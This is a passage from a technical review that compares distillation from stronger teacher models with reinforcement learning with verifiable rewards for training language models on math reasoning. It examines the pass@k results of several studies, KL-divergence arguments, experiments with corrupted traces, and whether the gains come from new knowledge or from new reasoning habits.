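The problem counts exaggerate how efficient distillation is. Each problem in the RLVR runs came with only a final answer, whereas each of the 920 distillation problems came with a worked solution thousands of tokens long. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers aren't directly comparable.

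Reinforcement learning didn't fail in these runs either. The base model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024, which suggests that DeepSeek-AI's run nearly tripled its accuracy, and ORZ raised pass@8 on HMMT from 10.0% to 38.3%. SimpleRL came closest to the failure that the distillation test is meant to diagnose, because its pass@8 on HMMT was slightly below the base model's and its accuracy was only 3.5 points higher. The student scored 34.6%, so the network could learn to solve many more of these problems. The results of the other two RLVR models show that better reinforcement learning could also have helped.

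Flaws in the reinforcement learning runs account for some of the gap. DAPO was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and on one MATH500 problem it worked out a fraction but gave an integer as its final answer. ORZ sometimes broke off mid-sentence and guessed, at about the length where training had cut its answers off. Hu's group suspect that such guesses were occasionally right during training and were rewarded.

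The group examined the student's writing to explain its lead. The base model and the RLVR models mostly worked through a fixed sequence of steps. The student, like R1, often wrote "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively" and then switched to a different approach. On AIME 2024 its responses averaged 13,975 tokens, compared with 7,916 for DAPO and 1,148 for the base model.

To test whether the student had learned more than a style, the researchers blocked it from producing these words. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 34.6% to 26.4% on HMMT, but it still roughly matched the best RLVR model on AIME and beat all three on HMMT. With the English words blocked, the student sometimes switched to Chinese to question a step or propose another approach. The researchers used GPT-4o to count self-checks and changes of approach, and it found more than half as many as without the block.

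So the student had learned to reconsider its work, and those particular words were only one way it did so. The counts are weaker evidence that reconsidering caused the higher scores, because they are totals per response, and a response ten times as long can contain more of anything being counted.

### Does distillation make more problems solvable?

Hu's pass@8 scores cover only a few attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues plotted pass@k over a wider range of k for four versions of one model: the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, an RLVR version called Oat-Zero, and DeepSeek-AI's distilled version. As is usual with RLVR, Oat-Zero was more accurate than the base model but had lower pass@k at large k. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. Yue's group concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the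 teacher and expands the range of problems the model can solve. Kim and colleagues attribute the same kind of gain to new knowledge.

The curves support the claim about solvable problems better than the claim about new patterns. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would usually show no success in 1,024, so distillation might only have made an extremely rare solution common. Whether the solution was absent or just extremely rare hardly matters for RLVR, but it matters for deciding whether the teacher taught the student the solution or elicited it.

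A smaller model showed a similar gain. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, in four stages. The first stage used a very large set of correct R1 traces, drawn from a pool of about ten million responses, and the second used a selection of harder ones. The third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model to prefer the correct response over an incorrect one to the same question. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning.

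| Stage completed | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| Distillation on the full set | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| Distillation on the selection | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| DPO | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Xu and colleagues report that distillation substantially raised Phi-4-Mini's pass@k on AIME 2024, and that reinforcement learning added about seven points on average. Their distillation curve shows the model after DPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. However, the incorrect responses used in DPO were ones that ordinary distillation would have discarded, so the model was still learning from text that other models had written, and the gain didn't depend on it finding solutions by itself.

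The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on the original Phi-4-Mini, so the experiment can't show that RLVR would have failed there. The results do suggest that exploration was difficult. Even after distillation, the researchers had to sample about 128 attempts at some hard problems to get one correct attempt. The distilled model also got worse on AIME as it trained with DAPO's algorithm. The final stage worked after the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong attempts, removed questions whose answers varied too much in length, and lowered the sampling temperature during training.

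### A comparison on the same questions

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used the same questions for both methods and got a different result. They compared the methods on eight base models, using Zeng's training sets of about 8,000 problems. For reinforcement learning, they trained some models with GRPO and used Zeng's finished GRPO models for the rest. For distillation, they trained each model for one epoch on one teacher trace per question, whether or not the trace's answer was right. The smallest student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the others learned from a Qwen2.5-14B trained the same way.

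The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math. The group lacked the computing power to run both methods in sequence on the larger models.

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
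| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than distillation for seven of the eight models. For six of those the lead was between 1.0 and 4.5 points, and the smaller leads could be due to chance, since a score near 75% on MATH500 alone has a standard error of about two points. The paper also cites the MATH collection as the source of Minerva Math, so two of the three tests probably share problems. The lead for Llama-3.1-8B was 28 points, which is so far from the rest that the result needs repeating.

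Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B models and plotted pass@k curves up to 128 attempts. The RLVR models scored higher at a single attempt, but the distilled models scored higher at large k.

Using both methods gave the best average for all five models the group tried it on. The gain over reinforcement learning alone was 1.3 points or less for the Qwen models, but 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for Gemma, whose base models had scored far lower. This pattern is consistent with distillation giving reinforcement learning more successes to reward, though using both methods also meant more training in total. In *Sequential Beats Joint*, by contrast, a warm start on traces from Qwen3-8B slightly hurt GRPO, so the effect may depend on which model produced the traces.

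**Why the two measures might diverge.** Javaheri's group explain the pattern with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can run from teacher to student or from student to teacher. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's distribution over complete solutions and $p_S$ for the student's. Fine-tuning on the teacher's samples minimises, on average,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\right]$$

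For reinforcement learning, imagine a nearly perfect teacher whose probability for a solution is proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. With the student and teacher swapped, the divergence becomes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}[r(y)]-H(p_S)+\text{constant}$$

where $H$ is entropy. Making this small is the same as maximising the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy, which is reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety.

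Suppose the teacher uses each of two correct methods half the time, while the student uses method A 99% of the time and method B 1%. The forward divergence, KL(teacher‖student), is 1.61, and the reverse divergence, KL(student‖teacher), is 0.64. If the student never uses method B, the forward divergence becomes infinite, but the reverse rises only to 0.69. Distillation minimizes the forward divergence, so it pushes the student to keep some probability on everything the teacher does. This helps at large k, but a student that can't carry out every method reliably will make more mistakes on single attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can settle on one method that works.

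The argument fits the curves, but the group calls part of it speculative. It also doesn't predict which method will be more accurate, since it would apply equally to R1's students, which were more accurate than their RLVR counterparts. It leaves out exploration too, which matters because a model can't settle on a correct method that it never samples.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model that gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. It often answered a question by writing a Python program and generating the program's output itself, since it had no way to run the code. Most of its correct answers came this way, and reinforcement learning made it use this method more. Distillation eliminated the code because the teacher's traces contained none. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B wrote little code and seldom reached a correct answer with it, and reinforcement learning eliminated what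 little there was.

Here RLVR had plenty of successes to reward, but rewarding them reinforced a poor method. Counting successes alone would not reveal this, so it helps to read some of the correct traces before blaming a disappointing run on exploration or capacity.

The code habit also affects how we read Yue's figure, which shows results for the same base model. Javaheri's group found the habit after training with two reinforcement learning recipes, one of them apparently Oat-Zero's. The gap between the distilled model and Oat-Zero may therefore be larger than it would be with a more typical base model. This doesn't affect Yue's main claim, which compares the distilled model with the base model.

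**Changing the traces.** The group also tried to improve distillation. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Standard distillation | 89.0% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Only correct traces, from 8 attempts per question | 88.6% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| RLVR-trained teacher of the student's own size | 88.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
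| Teacher: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 87.4% | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| Teacher: Qwen3-14B | 83.5% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Questions from s1K, a small curated set | 88.7% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 78.8% | 82.2% |

Filtering out wrong answers (rejection sampling) raised scores by less than a point, as did using the smaller teacher. Giving the teacher 32 or 64 attempts per question worked slightly worse than giving it eight. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper's tables list 61.1% without filtering and 42.9% with it, which contradicts the text's claim that filtering helped by about one point. One of these scores is probably a mistake, or the two runs differed in some other way.

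The group tried distillation with more traces and longer training on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. With the harder question set, one trace per question and one epoch gave 47.4%. Five epochs gave 46.3%, and eight traces per question gave 46.0%. Reinforcement learning had reached 48.5% with the easier set. Neither change closed the gap, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain why distillation from this kind of teacher scored lower.

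The two reasoning models were the worst teachers. Qwen3-14B's student scored 26 points below the untrained model on MATH500, but slightly above it on GSM8K. Answer length is a likely cause. Javaheri's group allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, while Hu's student, which had learned from R1, averaged 4,239 on MATH500. A student that writes answers that long would often hit that limit on MATH500 but could still finish the easier GSM8K problems. If that happened, these two rows mostly measure the effect of the token limit, which could be checked by counting the unfinished answers.

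### Why the results disagree

The five studies differ on nearly every choice an experimenter has to make:

| Study | Base model | Teacher | Traces | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5-32B | R1 | 800,000 | Over 10,000 steps, 512 attempts each | AIME 2024: distilled 72.6%, RLVR 47.0% | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | R1 | 920 | Three public models, 8,000 to 57,000 problems | AIME 2024: distilled 61.2%, best RLVR 50.6% | Pass@8: distilled 82.7%, best RLVR 71.3% |
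| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 | 800,000 | One public model, Oat-Zero | Curves only | Distilled above base throughout |
| Xu and colleagues | Phi-4-Mini | R1 and public traces | Selected from about 10 million | Only after distillation and DPO | AIME 2024: 10.0% before, 43.3% distilled | Higher after distillation and DPO |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Eight models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly an RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-14B | About 8,000 | GRPO on the same questions | Easier tests: RLVR ahead for seven of eight | Distilled ahead at large k |

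The studies' results conflict only on single-attempt accuracy. In every study that compares pass@k for both methods, distillation does better once k is large enough. This agreement matters more than the conflict over accuracy when asking whether a base model can learn to solve problems it hardly ever solves.

The choice of test explains a good part of the dispute. Javaheri's group also compared two 32-billion-parameter models, DAPO's and one distilled from R1, apparently DeepSeek-AI's own. On their three tests, DAPO averaged 93.6% and the distilled model 91.4%. The order reverses on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where DeepSeek-AI measured 72.6% for its distilled model and Hu's group measured 50.6% for DAPO. The two groups used different settings, but that is unlikely to produce a 22-point gap.

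This reversal is expected, because RLVR has far fewer successes to reward when Qwen2.5-32B attempts the hardest problems. Llama-3.2-3B started at 2.2% and still gained more from reinforcement learning, which seems not to fit this explanation. But it solved only 0.8% of GSM8K's grade-school problems when giving one answer per question without random sampling. That is low for a model of its size, so it may have failed mainly because it didn't state its answers in a usable form.

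The comparison also depends on how answers are scored. Hu's group reported 68.0% for DAPO on MATH500, while Javaheri's group reported 91.6% for what appears to be the same model. With the second figure, Hu's student leads DAPO on that test by two points instead of 26. Scoring is less likely to distort the AIME comparison, because AIME answers are whole numbers, like the ones DAPO trained on.

Teacher strength probably explains much of the rest. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems, while the Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek-AI trained with RLVR solved 47.0%, so there was much to learn from R1's traces. Javaheri's usual teacher was trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the models it was compared with, and was at most a few times larger than the bigger students, so it may have had little to teach them that they couldn't learn without it. The poor results with the two reasoning teachers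 appear to count against this explanation, but the token limit makes them hard to trust. The limit may not fully explain those results, however, because the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 90.2% on MATH500, apparently under the same limit.

The Llama-3.1-8B results are the clearest sign that a poor distillation result isn't necessarily caused by the base model. The model scored 24.2% on MATH500 when trained on about 8,000 traces from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, and 59.0% when trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions. DeepSeek-AI's distilled version of the same base model, trained on 800,000 samples from R1, scored 89.1%. The two distilled versions differed in teacher, questions, number of traces and token limit, so we can't say how much each contributed to the gap.

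The number of traces only partly explains the results. Hu's student beat the RLVR models with about a ninth as many traces as Javaheri's students, but it had a stronger teacher, harder questions and a larger network. Training Phi-4-Mini on two curated sets of about 1,000 traces or fewer lowered its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 6.7% with LIMO and 3.0% with s1K.

To separate these causes, a comparison would need to give both methods the same hard questions, use a teacher much stronger than the RLVR model, and allow every model enough tokens to finish. It would also need to report results separately for problems the base model never solved in repeated sampling. An average over the whole test mixes those problems with ones where RLVR had successes to reward from the start. A model can therefore have a lower average and still be the only one that learned anything on the problems that made the original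 run fail.

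## Separating new knowledge from new ways of reasoning

A distilled student's gain can come from new knowledge in the teacher's traces or from better habits of reasoning. For example, a trace about remainders might use Fermat's little theorem and then test the result on a small number. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the theorem and the habit of checking at the same time.

Either kind of gain shows that the network can learn to solve the problems, but they suggest different reasons why the reinforcement learning run failed. If the student gained only better ways of reasoning, the base model already had the facts it needed, and the run might have succeeded with better exploration. If the student needed new facts, reinforcement learning would have had to discover them from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

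### A student that trains only on what it could already solve

Kim and colleagues tried to transfer a way of reasoning without any new knowledge. They sampled 256 attempts from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and dropped the problems it never solved. They assumed the base model already knew enough to solve the rest. The teacher, QwQ-32B, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem. The researchers picked up to four correct ones at random and fine-tuned the base model on them. They call the result the *reasoning-only* model.

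The teacher solved 76.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% within 256, so the base model had room to learn from it. For comparison, the group also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had trained from the same base on 800,000 samples from R1.

Reasoning-only distillation raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68%. On both MATH500 and AIME 2025, the student had a higher pass@k than the base model at small k, but the base model caught up and then overtook it as k grew. The pass@k curves also converged when the experiment was repeated with Qwen2.5-3B. DeepSeek-AI's model stayed above the base model at every k and reached 70.0% on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts, compared with the base model's 56.7%.

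That is 21 problems against 17 on a 30-problem exam. The margin is small, but leaked answers are unlikely to explain it, because the contest took place after DeepSeek-AI released its model. The MATH500 curves showed the same pattern.

The group then compared how often each model solved individual MATH500 problems. The base model had solved 18 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of those, the reasoning-only model never solved seven, and DeepSeek-AI's model never solved two. Of the 34 problems that the base model had solved 5 to 16 times, ten fell into a lower range after reasoning-only distillation, and none did with DeepSeek-AI's model.

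Two or three of the 18 would probably drop to zero by chance, without any training. Chance could explain all seven only if the base model had solved nearly all 18 exactly once. In the other group, a similar calculation predicts about three drops to zero, but there were ten. So the reasoning-only student probably got worse at some hard problems.

From these results, Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation makes more problems solvable only when it introduces new knowledge. They think better reasoning patterns alone raise accuracy on the easier problems but lower it on some of the hardest, much as RLVR does.

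### Why this doesn't isolate knowledge

The two distilled models differed in much more than whether their traces contained new knowledge:

| | Reasoning-only model | DeepSeek-AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | R1, with 671 billion parameters |
| Traces | At most about 29,000 | 800,000 |
| Questions | MATH problems the base model had solved | Mathematics, programming, science and general questions |
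| Sampling temperature in the tests | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Any of these differences could have produced the gap in pass@k. The filter was supposed to be the important one, but the base model solved 97.2% of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so the researchers dropped only about 210. Keeping them would have added at most 840 traces, or about 3%. So few extra traces are unlikely to have made the reasoning-only model resemble DeepSeek-AI's. The experiment mostly shows that QwQ's solutions to ordinary MATH problems didn't raise this model's pass@k at large k.

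Dropping problems can also leave new knowledge in the remaining traces. Suppose the base model solves a counting problem once in 100 attempts by listing the cases, and the teacher solves it with a formula the base model has never used. The problem passes the filter, and the base model still learns a new technique from the teacher's trace.

Conversely, a problem with no successes doesn't necessarily require anything new. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, the model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so there is a 78% chance that 256 attempts all fail. If better habits raised its reliability to 80% per step, it would solve the problem about 11% of the time. A change in reasoning alone could therefore, in principle, make a zero-success problem solvable.

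The reasoning-only student may not have learned the teacher's way of reasoning well. It scored 68% on MATH500, about six points lower than the same base model scored after training on answers from a model of its own size, in an experiment described below. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found that students this small usually do worse with long traces like QwQ's than with short ones. If the traces suited the student badly, its flat pass@k is weak evidence of what reasoning patterns can do without new knowledge.

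Kim, Shrestha and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the role of new knowledge. The NeurIPS version of *RLVR vs. Distillation* presents it as a conjecture, and reports as a finding only that distillation doesn't always make more problems solvable. The earlier version already acknowledged that future work would need a more rigorous way to measure and control knowledge transfer.

A better control would use harder problems, about half of which the base model fails. One student would train on problems the base model had solved and another on problems it hadn't, with the same teacher and the same number of traces. If only the second student improved at large k, the case for new knowledge would be much stronger. That result still wouldn't be conclusive, since harder problems may also require more careful reasoning.

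### Learning from a teacher of the same size

Another way to keep out new knowledge is to use a teacher that was never trained on a larger model's solutions. Kim and colleagues used an RLVR-trained version of their base model as such a teacher. The base model learned far more from this teacher's correct answers than from its own.

They used up to eight correct answers to each MATH training problem and ran the comparison at two sizes, training the larger twin themselves and using a public model for the smaller. The figures are accuracies on the MATH training problems and on MATH500:

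| Model | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, test | 3B, training | 3B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.0% | 62.6% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| Base, trained on its own answers | 74.7% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 58.7% |
| Base, trained on the twin's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 64.5% |
| Twin | 80.9% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| Twin, trained on its own answers | 84.4% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 64.4% |

The larger student solved 73.6% of its training problems whether it learned from the twin's answers or from the base model's own correct answers. On new problems, it scored almost six points higher when it had learned from the twin. The twin's answers must therefore have contained something that carried over to other problems and was less common in the base model's correct answers.

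The accuracy gain of more than ten points can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge, so a student can improve that much from a better way of reasoning. The gain also had little to do with how thoughtful the answers looked, since the twins' answers were about as long as the base models' and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

The prompt may have contributed to the smaller model's gain. The researchers gave the public twin its developers' recommended prompt format but gave the base model only the question. Some of the benefit of the twin's answers could have come from their format, although the larger model also gained nearly ten points.

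The group interprets the results as evidence that RLVR lets a model write good answers that were absent from its output before. The data don't require that conclusion. Yue's group and Karan and Du both found that RLVR-trained models mostly write text to which the base model already gives a high probability. The twins may simply be writing the base models' better answers without the worse ones.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $p(x)$ for its success rate. Fine-tuning on its own correct answers trains it towards

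$$q(y\,|\,x)=\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)\,r(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This removes wrong answers but leaves the ratio between any two correct ones unchanged, so a careful solution gains nothing on a careless one that happened to work.

Suppose a model reasons carefully half the time, with 90% success, and carelessly the other half, with 50% success. Its accuracy is 70%, and 64% of its correct answers come from careful reasoning. If training on those correct answers makes it careful 64% of the time, its accuracy rises to about 76%. Each further round on fresh samples multiplies the odds of careful reasoning by 1.8, so after five rounds in total the model is careful 95% of the time and 88% accurate. RLVR keeps training on fresh samples, so the twin's answers can reflect many such rounds, while self-distillation used only one.

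The base models' majority votes fit this account. The most common of 256 answers was right on 72.0% of MATH500 problems for the smaller base model and on 76.5% for the larger. The students that learned from the twins scored 74.2% and 64.5% with a single attempt. They could have reached most of that accuracy by giving the base model's most common answer more consistently. RLVR also made the final answers less varied at every level of difficulty.

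A direct test would be to fine-tune the base model on its own correct answers, sampled at a low temperature instead of the 0.9 that Kim's group used. If those answers taught it as much as the answers from its RLVR-trained twin did, there would be no reason to think RLVR had produced anything the base model couldn't already write.

### Damaging the traces on purpose

An experimenter can also alter the traces to see which kinds of damage stop the student from learning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models in Kim's experiments and had already been instruction-tuned.

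The group changed the content of some traces and the structure of others. For the structural changes, a language model first split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning checked itself, backtracked or otherwise changed direction. The researchers then deleted some of the steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the final written solution at the end of each trace intact. The scores are averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC23 and the Olympiad benchmark:

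| Traces | Average |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Only traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

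(The paper's table lists 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%, the figure that the paper gives elsewhere.)

The student models trained on badly disordered traces copied the style of reasoning without gaining its benefit. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its answers with a word like "wait" or "alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, its answers grew to about nine times their original length, but its average score was slightly below the untrained model's. Researchers had earlier found similar superficial imitation in models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

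*Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, by Li, Cao and colleagues, originally had a subtitle claiming that structure matters and content doesn't. The published version dropped the subtitle but kept the finding that structure is critical. The evidence for that finding is good, but how structure compares with content depends on how much each is damaged. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by four points, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits.

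Randomising digits also removes less information than it seems to. The researchers replaced digits with random ones from 0 to 9, so about a tenth of the replacements restored the original. When they replaced 70% of the digits, the correct digit still appeared about 37% of the time and each wrong digit about 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still favour the correct digit over any given wrong one by about five to one. When the researchers randomised every digit, all ten became equally likely, and the student could hardly solve anything.

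None of these changes removed the teacher's knowledge. A trace with a wrong final answer can still apply the right theorem, and a trace with random digits still contains the algebra. The experiment separates accurate details from coherent reasoning, which is not the distinction Kim's group wanted to draw. It does show that knowledge in the wrong order isn't enough, since the shuffled traces contained all the teacher's facts but raised the average by only two points.

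Li and colleagues offer a second argument that the student learned little new knowledge. They repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the network's weights and trains a small correction to them. Earlier studies had found LoRA worse than full fine-tuning when a model has to absorb many facts, but here it did about as well. With 7,000 QwQ traces, for example, the two methods scored 57.2% and 57.3% on the Olympiad benchmark.

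The argument is suggestive, but LoRA doesn't strictly limit what a model can memorise. The group trained fewer than 5% of the model's 32 billion parameters, but 5% would be 1.6 billion, about the size of Kim's whole student.

A large student like this one may also have known the necessary mathematics already. Weaker students gained less. When Li's group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 17,000 traces from R1, the model improved only marginally on the Olympiad benchmark. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10% of those problems even with eight attempts at each. The students that improved most generally had base models that already found many solutions when sampled repeatedly. One would expect this pattern if a small set of coherent traces mainly elicits knowledge that the student already has.

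**Wrong traces before reinforcement learning.** A warm start on bad traces can still help reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters, on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and then trained it with GRPO. They introduced errors of six kinds that they had seen in a similar model's own failed attempts, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A program carried each error through the rest of the calculation. With different error types, positions and proportions, they trained 361 versions. The figures are pass@2 on GSM8K:

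| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that all contain errors (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight one-line sums, correct | – | 60.9% |
| Eight one-line sums, wrong | – | 69.3% |

Before GRPO, the errors were very harmful, unlike the wrong answers in Li's experiment. But QwQ's failed traces were long and probably contained many correct steps, whereas a GSM8K solution has only a few lines, and one error spoils most of what follows. The grading also contributed, because it checked only the final answer. The most harmful combination was a correct solution followed by a wrong final answer, which taught the student to get the graded part wrong.

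After GRPO, the damage almost disappeared. Even the worst of the 361 versions scored less than two points below the one trained on correct solutions. The students trained on only a few sums, right or wrong, usually did even better.

Eight wrong sums can teach the layout, with the working between one pair of markers and the answer after another, but they contain no useful knowledge or reasoning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the format from fine-tuning and discovers the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, the model's answers were poorly formatted, and the grader accepted only answers in exactly the right format. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO without a warm start solved 80.1% of the test problems, and none of the warm starts improved on that by as much as ten points.

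The eight-point gap between right and wrong sums is probably mostly chance, as there is no obvious reason why wrong ones should be better. The experiment also covers only one small model and one easy set of problems, and the untrained model already solved 22% of them on the first attempt. GRPO therefore had correct answers to reward from the start, so the results may not hold for problems the model never solves.

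If reinforcement learning fails on a base model but works after distillation, the experimenter can run a control by fine-tuning the original base model on a few trivial examples in the same format as the teacher's traces, then repeating the reinforcement learning. If this works equally well, the base model didn't need the teacher's reasoning for reinforcement learning to work.

### What students copy from their teachers

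Comparing the student's traces with the teacher's can also show what the student picked up. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a record of how the model moved around it. In each move, the model calculates something new, returns to an earlier point to verify it, or backtracks to try another approach.

To compare two traces, the group counted how often each kind of move followed each other kind, which gives a three-by-three table of probabilities for each trace. With $P$ and $P'$ for the two tables, the similarity is

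$$\text{Sim}_J=1-\text{JS}(P\,\|\,P')$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the patterns of moves are identical. A second score compares the shapes of the trees, based on how many nodes one would have to add or delete to turn one tree into the other.

The students were the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from R1. The group tested them on MATH-500 and on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers:

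| | 14B student and its base | 14B student and R1 | 32B student and its base | 32B student and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, moves | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, tree | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.716 |
| Game of 24, moves | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.834 | 0.893 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.294 | 0.435 |

Both students' patterns of moves were closer to R1's than to their own base models'. They had picked up R1's habits of checking and starting again. They hadn't clearly learned to break MATH problems down as R1 does, since their trees resembled their base models' about as much as R1's. The differences in that row are also too small to trust, because a language model extracted the trees, and people who checked its work on MATH-500 judged only about 80% of single extractions correct.

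Models can copy these habits without any training. When Zeng and colleagues put one to three of R1's traces into prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models' reasoning moves became more like R1's with each added trace, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. A student's resemblance to its teacher is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to solve anything new.

The distilled students explored more within a single answer, but a smaller share of their attempted solutions was correct. On the Game of 24, they were more accurate than their base models because they made more attempts and varied them more. The share of correct attempts is a somewhat unfair measure, since it counts every wrong attempt against a student that later finds the right answer. Still, it gives no evidence that the individual attempts improved.

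If that is generally true, it changes how we should read the pass@k comparisons. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $s$, one answer from the student contains $m$ independent tries, and the student recognises a correct one when it finds it. The chance that $k$ answers solve the problem is then

$$1-(1-s)^{mk}$$

If a fine-tuned model makes $m$ tries within each answer and the base model makes only one, the base model would need $mk$ attempts to do as well as the fine-tuned model does with $k$ answers. Li and colleagues found that on the Olympiad benchmark, one answer from a fine-tuned model did about as well as 2 to 16 attempts from the model before fine-tuning. At that rate, 256 answers from DeepSeek-AI's small model would match about 500 to 4,000 attempts from its base.

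Kim's group stopped at 512 attempts, near the bottom of that range. The base model solved no additional AIME problems between 256 and 512 attempts, so it might not have caught up even with 4,000. But without running the additional attempts, we can't tell whether R1's traces gave the student new knowledge or only taught it to keep trying.

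## Varying the number of traces and the size of the student

A handful of traces can't contain much mathematics. If a student improves greatly after training on 20 of them, it probably had most of the ability already, and the traces elicited it. If the same improvement takes hundreds of thousands of traces, the student could have learned many new techniques from them, so teaching is a more plausible explanation. Plotting the student's score against the number of traces is therefore another way to investigate where its gains came from.

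### Running and reading the curve

The experimenter draws a large pool of traces from one teacher and trains fresh copies of the student on random subsets of different sizes, such as 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The smallest sizes need several draws each, because one unusual trace affects a set of ten much more than a set of 10,000. The experimenter also tests the student before any training on traces, using the same questions and token limit. Training another copy on a few trivial examples in the right format shows how much of the gain from the first traces comes only from learning the format.

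Training length can distort the curve. If every copy makes one pass through its data, the copy with 100,000 traces gets 1,000 times as many updates as the copy with 100, and it may do better just because it trained longer. If every copy gets the same number of updates, the copies with few traces train on each one many times and may overfit. It is safest to tune the training separately for each number of traces.

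A convenient summary is the share of the total gain that the student has made after $D$ traces:

$$g(D)=\frac{s(D)-s(0)}{s(D_{\max})-s(0)}$$

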